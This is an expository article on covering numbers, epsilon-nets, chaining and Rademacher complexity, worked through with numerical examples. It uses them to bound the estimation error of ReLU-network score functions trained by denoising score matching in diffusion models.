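# Covering numbers and epsilon-nets in error bounds for neural-network score functions

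## Learning a score function from a finite sample

The covering number of an infinite set of functions measures its size by the smallest number of functions needed for every member of the set to lie within a distance ε of at least one of them. A finite collection of functions that meets this condition is called an epsilon-net, or cover. Statisticians use covers to bound the error of a procedure that picks one function out of infinitely many using limited data. *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki, 2023) applied the technique to diffusion models, which generate images, video and other data by turning random noise into samples step by step. These models use a neural network to approximate an unknown function, called the score function, and the bounds concern how far the approximation can be from the true score function.

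### The score function and its use

The score of a probability density p on d-dimensional space is ∇ log p(x), the gradient of the log-density with respect to x. It points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², the log-density is −x²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so the score is −x/σ², which points toward the mean and grows in proportion to the distance from it. The score doesn't depend on the density's normalising constant, because that constant only adds a term to the log-density whose gradient is zero. This is useful because nobody can compute the normalising constant for most interesting densities.

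A diffusion model starts from a *forward process*, which destroys data with noise. It shrinks a data point x_0 and adds Gaussian noise z:

x_t = m_t x_0 + σ_t z, with z ~ N(0, I).

Yakovlev and Puchkin (2025), in *Generalization error bound for denoising score matching under relaxed manifold assumption*, use the common choice m_t = e^(−t) and σ_t² = 1 − e^(−2t). At t = 0.1, the data point is scaled to 90% of its size and the noise has variance 0.18. At t = 3, the point is scaled to 5% of its size, the noise has variance 0.998, and x_t is almost pure noise. We write p_t for the density of x_t, and from here on "score function" means ∇ log p_t(x), one vector field for each noise level t.

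The same process has a continuous description as a stochastic differential equation, dX_t = −X_t dt + √2 dW_t, where W_t is Brownian motion. Its time-reversal is again an equation of this type, a result that *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) credits to Anderson:

dZ_t = (Z_t + 2∇ log p_{T−t}(Z_t)) dt + √2 dB_t.

If Z starts at random noise and follows the equation for a time T, the result is a sample from very nearly the data distribution. Every term in the equation is explicit except the score, which a diffusion model replaces with a *score network* s(x,t). This method is now used in medical imaging and genomics as well as for pictures, according to *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025). *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (2024) reviews several theorems which prove that the generated distribution is close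 to the data distribution if the score estimate is accurate. Those theorems assume this accuracy, and covering numbers help answer the separate question of whether n data points are enough to reach it.

### Training without knowing the target

The natural measure of a network's quality is the *mean-square score error*,

∫ E‖s(x_t,t) − ∇ log p_t(x_t)‖² dt, for t from t_0 to T,

where the expectation runs over noised data. The starting time t_0 is slightly above zero because the score can blow up as the noise vanishes. As a training objective this is useless as it stands, since p_t depends on the whole data distribution and the trainer has only a sample.

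*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) credits Hyvärinen with introducing score matching and Vincent with later connecting it to denoising. Hyvärinen used integration by parts to remove the unknown score from the objective. The resulting objective includes a term containing the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) state that the computation needed for this term grows, in the worst case, with the square of the dimension. Vincent's 2011 version needs less computation and is the one in general use.

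Vincent's idea was to condition on the clean point. Once x_0 is fixed, x_t is Gaussian with mean m_t x_0 and variance σ_t², so the score of this noise kernel follows from the one-dimensional example above: −(x_t − m_t x_0)/σ_t², which equals −z/σ_t. The trainer added the noise z and therefore knows it. *Denoising score matching* trains the network to predict −z/σ_t from x_t, and *Vincent's identity* guarantees that this amounts to matching the true score:

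E‖s(x_t,t) + z/σ_t‖² = E‖s(x_t,t) − ∇ log p_t(x_t)‖² + C_t,

where C_t does not depend on s. The reason is a familiar fact about least squares. Many clean points could have produced the same x_t, each with its own z, and the average of −z/σ_t over all of them is exactly the score at x_t. Regression on a noisy target recovers the target's conditional mean. C_t is the leftover scatter of the target around that mean, which no network can remove.

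The scatter can be large. If the data are standard Gaussian in one dimension, the score is −x at every t and C_t = 1/σ_t² − 1, which is about 4.5 at t = 0.1. Even a perfect network would have a training loss of about 4.5 at that noise level. Because the raw loss is a poor guide to quality, the theory uses the amount by which a network's loss exceeds this floor.

### Risk, excess risk and the function class

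Let ℓ(s,x) be the denoising loss of a network s on one clean data point x, averaged over the noise and integrated over time. The expected loss, or *risk*, is the average of ℓ(s,x) over the data distribution, and the *empirical risk* is its average over the sample x_1, …, x_n. The *excess risk* of s is its risk minus the risk of the true score function. By Vincent's identity, the constants in this difference cancel, so the excess risk equals the mean-square score error. The sample size n counts data points, and the noise average inside ℓ is exact in this set-up. Oko and colleagues separately treat the further error from drawing the noise at random.

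Training returns the *empirical minimiser* ŝ, the function with the lowest empirical risk in a *function class*, which is the set of functions that the procedure may return. Oko and colleagues use a class of ReLU networks (networks built from the operation max{0, x}) with limits on the depth L, the width W, the number S of non-zero weights, the size B of the largest weight, and the size of the output.

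The class of candidate score functions must be restricted. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, recall that without a restriction, the minimiser of the empirical risk is the score of a mixture of Gaussians centred at the (shrunken) training points, and sampling with it yields near-copies of the training data. For example, if the sample consists of −1 and 1, the unrestricted minimiser is (−x + m_t tanh(m_t x/σ_t²))/σ_t², and the reverse process run with it ends close to −1 or 1, whatever the true distribution looks like between them.

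Even in a restricted class, low empirical risk does not guarantee low expected loss. For a network fixed in advance, the average loss on n independent points is close to the expected loss when n is large. But training chose ŝ for its low loss on these n points, so its empirical risk is likely to be lower than its expected loss. Bounding this gap requires a guarantee that holds for every function in the class at once, and the class is infinite.

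### Three errors, in an example small enough to solve

"Approximation" can refer to several gaps, and a one-parameter example separates them. Let the data be standard Gaussian in one dimension, and consider the single noise level at which m_t² = σ_t² = 1/2. Then x_t is also standard Gaussian, and the true score is −x. Let the function class be the lines s(x) = −ax with a between 0 and 2. The minimiser of the empirical risk is â = 2/(1 + q), where q is the average of the squared data points.

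The *estimation error* is the error due to the finite sample. The true variance is 1, but with n = 100, q is typically off by about 0.14. If q = 1.14, then â = 0.935 and the excess risk is (1 − 0.935)², or about 0.004. With n = 10,000, the typical excess risk is roughly a hundredth of that.

The *approximation error* is the error of the best function in the class, and more data does not reduce it. In the example it is zero, because −x belongs to the class. If the class allowed only slopes of magnitude at most 0.8, the best candidate would be −0.8x, with an excess risk of 0.04. For neural networks, the approximation error shrinks as the network grows, but the estimation bound gets worse, so the choice of network size has to balance the two.

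The *discretisation error* comes from the proof. Every slope between 0 and 2 is within 0.02 of one of the fifty slopes 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and so on up to 1.98, so for x between −5 and 5 every line in the class is within 0.1 of one of the fifty lines with these slopes. These lines form an epsilon-net with ε = 0.1. Replacing a line with its nearest representative adds an error of at most a multiple of ε, and ε can be made as small as desired by using a larger net. Training still searches the whole class, since the net is used only in the proof. Writers on diffusion also use "discretisation error" for the separate error from simulating the reverse process in finite time steps. In computational geometry, "ε-net" has a different meaning, a subset of points that meets every range containing at least a fraction ε of the points.

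### Two ways of being close

The fifty lines are a net in the *supremum norm*, which measures the distance between two functions by their largest gap on a stated domain. The mean-square score error is an average, so it can differ greatly from the supremum distance.

Suppose two functions f and g differ by 10 on a narrow interval and are equal everywhere else, and that noised data fall in this interval with probability one in a million. Their supremum distance is 10, but their mean-square distance is 10² × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001, which is negligible for most purposes. In a sample of 10,000 noised points, there is a 99% chance that none falls in the interval, in which case f and g are identical on the sample. In the other 1% of cases, the average squared gap on the sample is at least 0.01, a hundred times its expected value. If the gap were a thousand times larger, the expected squared gap would be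 100, but 99% of samples would still show no difference between f and g.

So closeness in mean square over the population does not imply closeness over the sample, or vice versa. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Diffusion Model Training* (2023) shows that this is an obstacle for scores by constructing cases in which a wrong score nearly equals the true one wherever the samples fall. The wrong score has practically the same training loss as the true score, but its mean-square error over the population is large. This can happen even when the true distribution is a single Gaussian, if the class of candidates is as rich as a class of neural networks.

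Closeness in the supremum norm has no such problem. If two functions differ by at most ε at every point of the domain, they differ by at most ε on average over any sample and over the population as well, with no probability involved. This is why theorists build the net in the supremum norm although they want a guarantee in mean square. The closeness also passes from networks to their losses. For any target u,

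|‖s − u‖² − ‖s′ − u‖²| ≤ (‖s − u‖ + ‖s′ − u‖) · ‖s − s′‖,

so as long as the first factor stays bounded, a gap of ε between two networks becomes a gap of at most a multiple of ε between their losses.

The data cannot support a final guarantee in the supremum norm as well, because noised points rarely fall in regions of low density, so the training loss barely constrains the network there. Lai and colleagues identify these regions as where score estimates tend to be inaccurate. *On the Robustness of Langevin Dynamics to Score Function Error* (2026) accordingly calls average-error bounds more realistic than supremum bounds for a score learned from data.

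The weaker guarantee may not ensure good samples if it covers only one noise level. *The Tractability Landscape of Sampling with Inexact Scores* (2026) gives two one-dimensional distributions and a single approximate score whose average error (in an exponential-moment sense) is tiny for both, because it differs from each true score only where that distribution has little mass. Yet the probabilities that the two distributions assign to some events differ by more than 2/3. Diffusion models avoid this problem by using the scores at all noise levels, since known theorems guarantee good samples when the approximate scores are accurate on average across those levels. This is why the definition of the mean-square score error includes an integral over t.

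With these pieces the whole argument fits in five lines:

1. Choose an epsilon-net of N(ε) functions for the class of score networks, in the supremum norm.
2. For each function in the net, bound the probability that its average loss on n data points strays far from its expected loss.
3. Add up the N(ε) probabilities: except with probability η, no function in the net strays by more than an amount that grows with log(N(ε)/η) and falls with n.
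4. Swap the trained network ŝ for its nearest representative in the net, which changes the empirical and the expected loss by at most a multiple of ε.
5. Since no network in the class has a lower empirical risk than ŝ, its mean-square score error is at most a constant times the sum of the approximation, estimation and discretisation errors.

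## Finite covers and the union bound, 1959 to the 1990s

Andrey Kolmogorov defined the logarithm of the covering number in 1956, before anyone used it to analyse learning. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, he drew on information theory and had in mind a question connected with Hilbert's thirteenth problem, whether every function of three or more variables is a composition of functions of fewer variables. Covering numbers help answer this because a net for a class of smooth functions yields a net for their compositions. If a class of three-variable functions needs much larger nets than the compositions do, some of its members are not such compositions.

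In *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*, Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959) collected the results that Kolmogorov, his students and Babenko had obtained during the 1950s. In *Metric entropy in competitive on-line prediction*, Vovk (2018) traces one version of the concept to a 1932 paper by Pontryagin and Shnirel'man.

### Covers and packings

The *metric entropy* of a class of functions is log N(ε), the logarithm of its covering number. Kolmogorov took logarithms to base 2, so the entropy is the number of bits needed to specify a member of the net. If the net has 1,024 functions, ten bits are enough to describe any function in the class to within ε. Statisticians usually take natural logarithms, which changes only the constants.

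An *ε-packing* is a set of functions in the class whose pairwise distances all exceed ε, and the *packing number* M(ε) is the size of the largest one. The two numbers satisfy

M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

The right-hand inequality holds because a largest ε-packing is itself an epsilon-net. If some function in the class were more than ε away from every member of the packing, adding that function would give a larger packing. The left-hand inequality holds because any 2ε-packing has at most N(ε) members. Each member lies within ε of some function in a smallest epsilon-net, and two members can't lie within ε of the same function, because by the triangle inequality they would then be at most 2ε apart.

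One can therefore prove that no small net exists by exhibiting many functions that are far apart. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov called the base-2 logarithm of the packing number the *ε-capacity*. Their version of the inequality also allows nets whose members lie outside the class. Such a net may be smaller, but the same proof shows that it still has at least M(2ε) members.

### The entropy of smooth functions

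Suppose that the functions live on the d-dimensional unit cube and have smoothness β. For β = 1 this means that they are Lipschitz: |f(x) − f(y)| is at most a constant times the distance between x and y. For a larger whole number β, it means roughly that all derivatives up to order β stay below a fixed constant. In the supremum norm, the metric entropy of this class is of order

ε^(−d/β).

*Efficient Interpolation of Density Estimators* (2020) attributes the upper bound to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov and gives a short proof of a slightly weaker bound. The proof divides the cube into about ε^(−d/β) cells of side ε^(1/β). On each cell, a polynomial matches the function up to a constant multiple of ε, and the polynomial is determined by its values at a fixed number M of points. Rounding each value to a multiple of ε leaves at most C/ε possibilities, so there are at most (C/ε) raised to the power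 M ε^(−d/β) combinations in total. The logarithm of this number is of order ε^(−d/β) log(1/ε).

The extra factor log(1/ε) arises because the count treats neighbouring cells as unrelated. Once the function's approximate values and derivatives in one cell are known, Taylor's theorem limits those in the next cell to a fixed number of rounded values, whatever ε is. Counting cell by cell therefore removes the logarithm. *Towards Empirical Process Theory for Vector-Valued Functions* (2022) extends the piecewise-polynomial method to vector-valued functions, such as score functions.

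Because the exponent is d/β, the entropy grows exponentially with the dimension d. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.1 the entropy is 10 for Lipschitz functions of one variable and 10^10 for Lipschitz functions of ten variables. With β = 5, the entropy for ten variables is only 100. For functions on 32 × 32 colour images, which have 3,072 coordinates, it is 10^1536 even with β = 2.

*Sampling, Metric Entropy and Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) contrasts the power-law growth of entropy for smooth functions with growth of only log²(1/ε) for a class of analytic functions. In *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, Rinaldo and Choe (2016) compare volumes to show that the entropy of a ball in p-dimensional space lies between p log(1/ε) and p log(1 + 2/ε). Neural networks with a fixed architecture resemble this last case because each has finitely many weights, but the number of weights, p, can be enormous.

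Statisticians took up these calculations because, according to *Entropy of Convex Functions on ℝ^d* (2015), accurate entropy bounds determine the optimal rates of convergence in estimation problems. The calculations are still not finished. Mathematicians have studied functions with bounded mixed derivatives since the late 1950s, but *A remark on the entropy numbers of mixed smoothness classes* found the correct orders of the entropy numbers in the uniform (supremum) norm for large smoothness only in November 2026.

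### From one function to the whole class

Let f be a function that predicts y from x, with a loss between 0 and 1. Assume the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, so changing the prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most that amount. Write R(f) for the expected loss and R_n(f) for the average loss on n independent data points. The aim is to bound the gap |R_n(f) − R(f)| for every f in the class at once.

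For a single f chosen before the data arrive, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|R_n(f) − R(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

The proof uses exponentials of the losses. Any random variable X between 0 and 1 satisfies E exp(λ(X − EX)) ≤ exp(λ²/8). Because the data points are independent, n such factors multiply, and by Markov's inequality the average exceeds its mean by at least t with probability at most exp(nλ²/8 − nλt). Setting λ = 4t minimizes this bound and gives exp(−2nt²). The same bound holds for deviations below the mean, so the probability of a deviation of at least t in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). With n = 10,000, the gap for one function is at most 0.014 with probability at least 95%.

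Now take an epsilon-net of N(ε) functions in the supremum norm, also chosen before the data arrive. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the *union bound*. So the probability that any function in the net has a gap of t or more is at most 2N(ε) exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to η and solving for t gives

t = sqrt(log(2N(ε)/η)/(2n)).

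The argument works because t depends on the size of the net only through its logarithm. For a net of 2^100 functions, which is more than 10^30, t is 0.060 at the same n and probability, less than five times its value for a single function.

It remains to pass from the net to the class. Let f be any function in the class and g its nearest representative in the net. Then

|R(f) − R_n(f)| ≤ |R(f) − R(g)| + |R(g) − R_n(g)| + |R_n(g) − R_n(f)|.

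The predictions of f and g differ by at most ε at every point, so their losses do too, and both the first and the last term are at most ε. The middle term is at most t because g belongs to the net. With probability at least 1 − η, therefore, every f in the class satisfies

|R(f) − R_n(f)| ≤ 2ε + sqrt(log(2N(ε)/η)/(2n)).

Because this holds for all f simultaneously, it holds for the function that any training method selects. If Δ denotes the right-hand side, the empirical minimiser has an expected loss at most 2Δ above that of the best function in the class. This follows because the minimiser's expected loss exceeds its empirical loss by at most Δ, its empirical loss is no higher than the best function's, and the best function's empirical loss exceeds its expected loss by at most Δ.

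A squared error such as the denoising loss does not meet the two conditions as it stands. For a loss between 0 and b that changes by at most Λ times the change in the prediction, the same proof gives a bound of 2Λε plus b times the square root. Both b and Λ can be large for score networks, and much of the later work tries to control them.

### A class of zigzags

The 1-Lipschitz functions on [0,1] with f(0) = 0 have a net that is easy to draw. The loss here is |f(x) − y|, capped at 1. Gao (2025), in *Metric Entropy*, covers the class with zigzags. The interval is divided into 1/ε steps of length ε, where 1/ε is assumed to be a whole number, and each zigzag has slope +1 or −1 on each step. There are two choices per step, so there are 2^(1/ε) zigzags.

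The zigzag near a given function g starts at zero, and its slopes are chosen from left to right. It goes up on a step if g at the end of that step is at or above the zigzag's current height, and down otherwise. If the gap is at most ε at the start of a step and the zigzag goes up, then g at the end of the step is at least as high as the zigzag was at the start, so g is at most ε below the zigzag. It is also at most ε above, because g can't have risen faster than the zigzag. During an upward step, g minus the zigzag never increases, so its absolute value is largest at one of the two ends, where it is at most ε. The downward case is the mirror image. The zigzags therefore form a net of radius ε, and N(ε) ≤ 2^(1/ε). Gao concludes only that the radius is 3ε.

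With n = 10,000 and η = 0.05, the theorem gives the following bounds.

| ε | Size of net | 2ε | Square-root term | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2^50 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.084 |
| 0.01 | 2^100 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| 0.005 | 2^200 | 0.010 | 0.084 | 0.094 |

A finer net represents the class more accurately but contains more functions. The best radius here is about 0.013, which gives a bound of 0.079. Choosing the net's functions more carefully would hardly improve the bound. Any two different zigzags with 99 steps are 2/99 apart, which is more than 0.02, at the end of the first step on which their slopes differ. The 2^99 zigzags therefore form a packing, and by the inequality between packings and covers, the smallest net of radius 0.01 has at least 2^99 members.

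As n grows, the best radius and the bound both shrink like n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as much data. More generally, if the entropy is of order ε^(−γ), with γ = d/β for smooth functions, balancing the two terms gives a bound of order n^(−1/(2+γ)).

Vovk uses nets in a setting without probability. A forecaster predicts observations one at a time by combining the predictions of all the functions in a net, and its squared loss is compared with that of the best function in the class. The forecaster's average excess loss over n rounds is at most a constant times log N(ε)/n + ε, apart from smaller terms. For the zigzag class this is of order n^(−1/2), which improves on n^(−1/3) because the entropy appears without a square root. Squared loss makes this improvement possible and also allows faster bounds for regression.

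### Nets at every scale

The union bound adds the failure probabilities of all N(ε) representatives and ignores how their gaps are related. But neighbouring functions in a fine net have almost the same loss on every data point, so their gaps are almost the same too. *Chaining*, which Richard Dudley developed for Gaussian processes in the 1960s, uses this similarity.

Chen and Jin (2020), in *Random Processes and Chaining*, describe chaining as a multi-scale version of the net argument. It uses nets of radius 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. For a function f, let f_k be its nearest representative in the net of radius 2^(−k). The gap of f is the gap of f_0 plus a sum of small corrections, each the change in the gap from f_(k−1) to f_k.

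Since f_(k−1) and f_k are both close to f, they are at most 3 · 2^(−k) apart. The difference between their losses is no larger than this, and its average over n data points typically strays from its mean by only about 2^(−k)/√n. The number of possible pairs is at most N(2^(−k))², whose logarithm is just twice the entropy. So a union bound over the pairs costs about

2^(−k) · sqrt(log N(2^(−k))/n).

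The finest nets still have the most members, but the factor 2^(−k) now multiplies their cost. Adding up the scales gives *Dudley's entropy integral*: the expected value of the largest gap in the class is at most a constant times

(1/√n) ∫ sqrt(log N(ε)) dε, for ε from 0 to the diameter of the class.

For the zigzag class, log N(2^(−k)) is 2^k log 2, so each scale adds about 71% as much to the sum as the one before. The sum is therefore finite, and the bound falls like n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−1/3). Halving the bound takes four times as much data instead of eight. Chen and Jin obtain the same rate with a cruder net of (1/ε)^(1/ε) step functions. Their integral is √(2π), or about 2.5, compared with about 1.7 for the zigzags, so the cruder net increases the integral by only about 50%. They bound the largest difference between sample average and expectation over all 1-Lipschitz functions, which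 is also the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the distribution it came from.

The gain is smaller for richer classes. If the entropy is of order ε^(−γ) with γ ≥ 2, the integral down to zero is infinite. The lecture notes *Chaining and Covering* state a version that stops at a radius τ and pays for the remainder directly:

τ + (1/√n) ∫ sqrt(log N(ε)) dε, for ε from τ upward.

For γ > 2, chaining with the best choice of τ gives a bound of order n^(−1/γ), while a single net gives n^(−1/(2+γ)). For Lipschitz functions of ten variables, these are n^(−1/10) and n^(−1/12). Halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data with chaining and 4,096 times as much with a single net, and neither is practical.

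### Distances measured on the sample

Some classes are easy to learn but have no finite net in the supremum norm. One example is the class of step functions on [0,1] that are 0 below a threshold c and 1 from c onward. Any two of them differ by 1 somewhere, so for ε below 1/2 no function lies within ε of both, and a net would need infinitely many members. On a sample of n points, however, these functions produce at most n + 1 patterns of zeros and ones. If distance is measured as the average difference over the sample points, about 50 thresholds suffice for a net of radius 0.01.

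David Pollard, in a 1984 book on empirical processes, used covering numbers of this kind to bound the largest gap. For functions with values between 0 and b, the probability that any gap exceeds t is at most

8 · E[N_1(t/8)] · exp(−nt²/(128b²)),

where N_1 is the covering number in the average distance on the sample, and the expectation runs over samples. David Haussler extended this approach in 1992 to general losses and to neural networks. He also showed that for many classes N_1(ε) is at most a polynomial in 1/ε whose degree, the pseudo-dimension, depends on the class and not on the sample.

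Such a proof faces two obstacles. Functions that are close on the sample may not be close over the population, and a net built from the sample isn't fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to its members. *Symmetrisation* deals with both by introducing a hypothetical second sample of n points, independent of the first. If some function's average on the real sample is far from its expectation, that average is probably also far from the function's average on the second sample, which is likely to be close to the expectation. The proof can therefore compare two finite samples instead of comparing one sample with the population.

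The two points in each pair (one real, one imaginary) have the same distribution, so swapping them at random changes no probabilities. A swap reverses the sign of the difference between the function's values at the two points. One can therefore hold all 2n points fixed and treat only the signs as random. Only a function's values at these points then matter. The net is also fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound work as before.

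The random signs also lead to a measure of size that doesn't mention nets. The *Rademacher complexity* of a class F on a sample x_1, …, x_n is

E sup (1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i),

where the supremum runs over f in F and each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It measures how closely functions in the class can match random signs. A single function has complexity 0, because its sum averages out. The class of all functions with values between −1 and 1 has complexity 1 if the sample points are distinct, since some function in it matches any signs exactly. Neykov and Akpinar (2019), in *Advanced Statistical Theory II*, define the complexity for a set of vectors, without the factor 1/n. For a function class, the vectors are the lists of values (f(x_1), …, f(x_n)). By symmetrisation, the expected value of the largest amount by which R(f) exceeds R_n(f) is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the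 losses, averaged over samples.

In most cases the complexity is hard to compute exactly, so a bound on it comes from nets again. Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, proves by chaining that it is at most

4α + 12 ∫ sqrt(log N_2(ε)/n) dε, for ε from α upward,

for any α ≥ 0. Here N_2 is the covering number in the root-mean-square distance on the sample. For the step functions N_2(ε) grows only like 1/ε², so the integral is finite and the complexity is of order n^(−1/2), although their covering number in the supremum norm is infinite.

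A better rate in n does not by itself mean a smaller bound at realistic sample sizes, because the constants matter. For the zigzag class with n = 10,000, Kakade's bound on the complexity is about 0.2, so the bound on the expected gap is about 0.4, whereas the single net gave 0.08. With these constants, chaining gives a smaller bound than the single net only above roughly 200 million data points. A sharper analysis would lower that number.

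Functions that are close in the supremum norm are also close on any sample, so a net in that norm works for every sample, and its size bounds N_1 and N_2 from above. Where such a net exists, one calculation of log N(ε) is enough for the union bound, chaining and Rademacher complexity.

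## Covering a class of neural networks, 1990s to 2026

A neural network has finitely many weights, so rounding each weight to a grid turns a class of networks with a fixed architecture into a finite set. If the grid is fine enough, each network's output stays within ε of its rounded version's output. The rounded networks then form an epsilon-net, whose elements can be counted.

Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett's 1999 textbook contains an early bound related to this one. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, and Suzuki (2018), in *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning*, proved versions for deep ReLU networks. Suzuki later co-wrote the 2023 paper that applied covering numbers to diffusion models.

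### How far rounding moves the output

Take a network with L layers of weights and at most W units in each layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant (a *bias*) for each unit. Every layer except the last then applies the ReLU. All weights, including the biases, lie between −B and B with B ≥ 1, and the inputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose a second network has the same architecture, and each of its weights differs from the corresponding weight in the first by at most h.

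A unit adds at most W inputs, each multiplied by a weight of size at most B, and a bias of size at most B. If the inputs to a layer have size at most a, with a ≥ 1, its outputs have size at most B(W+1)a. After k − 1 layers, the signals have size at most (B(W+1))^(k−1). If two inputs to a layer differ by at most δ in each coordinate, the outputs differ by at most BWδ, because the ReLU never increases a difference.

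Now turn the first network into the second by changing one layer at a time. Changing the weights of layer k moves that layer's outputs by at most

h(W+1) · (B(W+1))^(k−1),

and the L − k layers after it magnify this by at most (BW)^(L−k). The product is at most h · B^(L−1) · (W+1)^L, whichever layer it is. Adding up the L changes shows that the outputs of the two networks differ by at most

h · L · B^(L−1) · (W+1)^L.

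For example, a network with 10 inputs, three layers of weights, 10 units in each layer and weights between −1 and 1 has 3 × (100 + 10) = 330 weights. The signals entering the three layers have size at most 1, 11 and 111. Changing the first layer moves its outputs by at most 11h, which the next two layers can magnify to 1,100h. The second layer contributes at most 1,110h and the third 1,111h, for a total of 3,321h. The general formula is slightly cruder and gives 3 × 11³ h = 3,993h, or about 4,000h. Taking h = 0.0000025 therefore keeps each output within 0.01.

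### Counting the rounded networks

A grid with spacing 2h has about B/h points between −B and B, and every weight is within h of one of them. If there are S weights, there are about (B/h)^S rounded networks. Choosing h so that the output moves by at most ε gives

log N(ε) ≤ S log(L · B^L · (W+1)^L / ε).

In the example there are about 400,000 grid points, and the natural logarithm of 400,000 is 12.9. The logarithm of the net's size is therefore 330 × 12.9, or about 4,300, which means the net has roughly 10^1,850 members. This grid keeps each of the ten outputs within 0.01. Keeping the Euclidean distance between the output vectors below 0.01 requires a grid finer by a factor of √10, which adds 380 to the logarithm.

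Many theorems use *sparse* networks, in which at most S weights are non-zero but the class doesn't specify which ones, so the net must cover every choice of positions. A network with L layers of width W has LW(W+1) positions. There are at most (LW(W+1))^S ways to choose S of them, so the logarithm of the net's size grows by at most S log(LW(W+1)). If only 50 of the 330 weights are non-zero, their values contribute 645 to the logarithm and the choice of positions contributes 138.

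Both contributions fit into the simpler bound in Suzuki's lemma,

log N(ε) ≤ 2SL log(L · max(B,1) · (W+1)/ε),

which is usually written log N(ε) ≲ S · L · log(L · W · max(B,1)/ε). The simplification has a price. For the 330-weight network, Suzuki's formula gives about 16,000 instead of 4,300, partly because it multiplies log(1/ε) by the depth.

Schmidt-Hieber's lemma has the same form for weights between −1 and 1. He also shows that S can replace the width inside the logarithm, since a network with S non-zero weights can't use more than S units in any layer. The bound then hardly depends on the total number of weights in the architecture. He was motivated by networks such as AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million weights trained on 1.2 million images. In his theory, the number of non-zero weights serves as the dimension. But ordinary training does not look for the best network with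 a given number of non-zero weights, and Suzuki acknowledges that computing that network exactly is hard in practice.

The next table shows how the direct count for the example responds to changes.

| Network | log N(ε) |
|---|---|
| 3 layers, width 10, B = 1, ε = 0.01 | 4,300 |
| Same, with ε = 0.0001 | 5,800 |
| Same, with B = 10 | 6,500 |
| Same, with B = 1,000 | 11,100 |
| Same, with 6 layers | 13,700 |
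| Same, with 20 inputs and width 20 | 18,700 |
| Same, with only 50 non-zero weights | 780 |

The radius ε has little effect on the entropy of the network class. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 increases the entropy by about a third, whereas for Lipschitz functions of ten variables the same change raises it from about 10^20 to 10^40, ignoring constants. A proof can therefore use a very small ε, such as 1/n, without increasing the entropy much.

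The entropy depends on the weight bound B only through log B, but the depth L multiplies this logarithm. Each layer can magnify a signal by a factor proportional to B, so the total magnification includes a factor of B^L, whose logarithm is L log B. In the example, allowing weights a thousand times larger makes the entropy 2.6 times as large. Doubling the depth more than triples the entropy, because there are twice as many weights and each needs a finer grid.

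Without a limit on the weights, the class contains the lines ax for every slope a, which have no finite net even on [0,1]. Clipping the outputs to [−1,1] solves this problem if distance is an average, but not in the supremum norm, where the class still has no finite net because steep ramps come arbitrarily close to the step functions of the last section. For clipped ReLU networks with unlimited weights, Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, prove that the entropy in root-mean-square distance is at most a constant times W²L² log(WL) log(1/ε), whatever the distribution of the inputs.

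### Why a better count would not help much

Rounding yields only an upper bound. Neighbouring grid points might produce almost the same function, in which case a much smaller net would do. Ou and Bölcskei proved the first lower bounds that match the count. For fully connected ReLU networks with inputs in [0,1]^d, one output, weights between −B and B, and both W and L at least 60, the entropy lies between two constant multiples of

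W²L · log((W+1)^L · B^L / ε)

for every ε below 1/2. The factor W²L is roughly the number of weights, and the logarithm is roughly the number of bits per weight that the grid needs.

The lower bound comes from a packing. Ou and Bölcskei consider functions of one variable that are linear between equally spaced breakpoints. Networks that use half the available layers can produce all such functions with about W²L breakpoints, as long as their values are very small. The remaining layers multiply these functions by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. The heights at the breakpoints can therefore range over an interval exponentially larger than ε, so each height can take a huge number of clearly different values. The class has about as many free heights as weights, and each height carries about as much information as a weight on the grid.

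The bound holds for both the average and the largest difference over the cube. So these nets are large even when distance is measured by the average instead of the supremum norm, at least when the inputs are spread evenly.

The upper and lower bounds match in growth rate but not in their constants, which are 30 and about 1/92,000,000 and so differ by a factor of 2.8 billion. For W = L = 60, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is less than one bit, while rounding gives about 81 million bits. Ou and Bölcskei chose the constants to keep the proof simple and say that they can be improved. Their theorem rules out a count that grows more slowly with width, depth, weight size or 1/ε, but it leaves open whether there is a net whose logarithm is a thousand times smaller.

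They also treat two related classes:

- For sparse networks, the number of non-zero weights replaces W²L if it is smaller. The lower bound has √(S/L) in place of W inside the logarithm when S/L is small compared with W², so the bounds can differ by a logarithmic factor. The lower bound also requires S to be at least a constant times d²L.
- For networks whose weights have a fixed number of binary digits, the entropy stops growing once ε is small enough, because a finite class is its own net. If the 330 weights of the example are stored in 16 bits each, there are at most 2^5,280 networks, and the entropy never exceeds 3,660.

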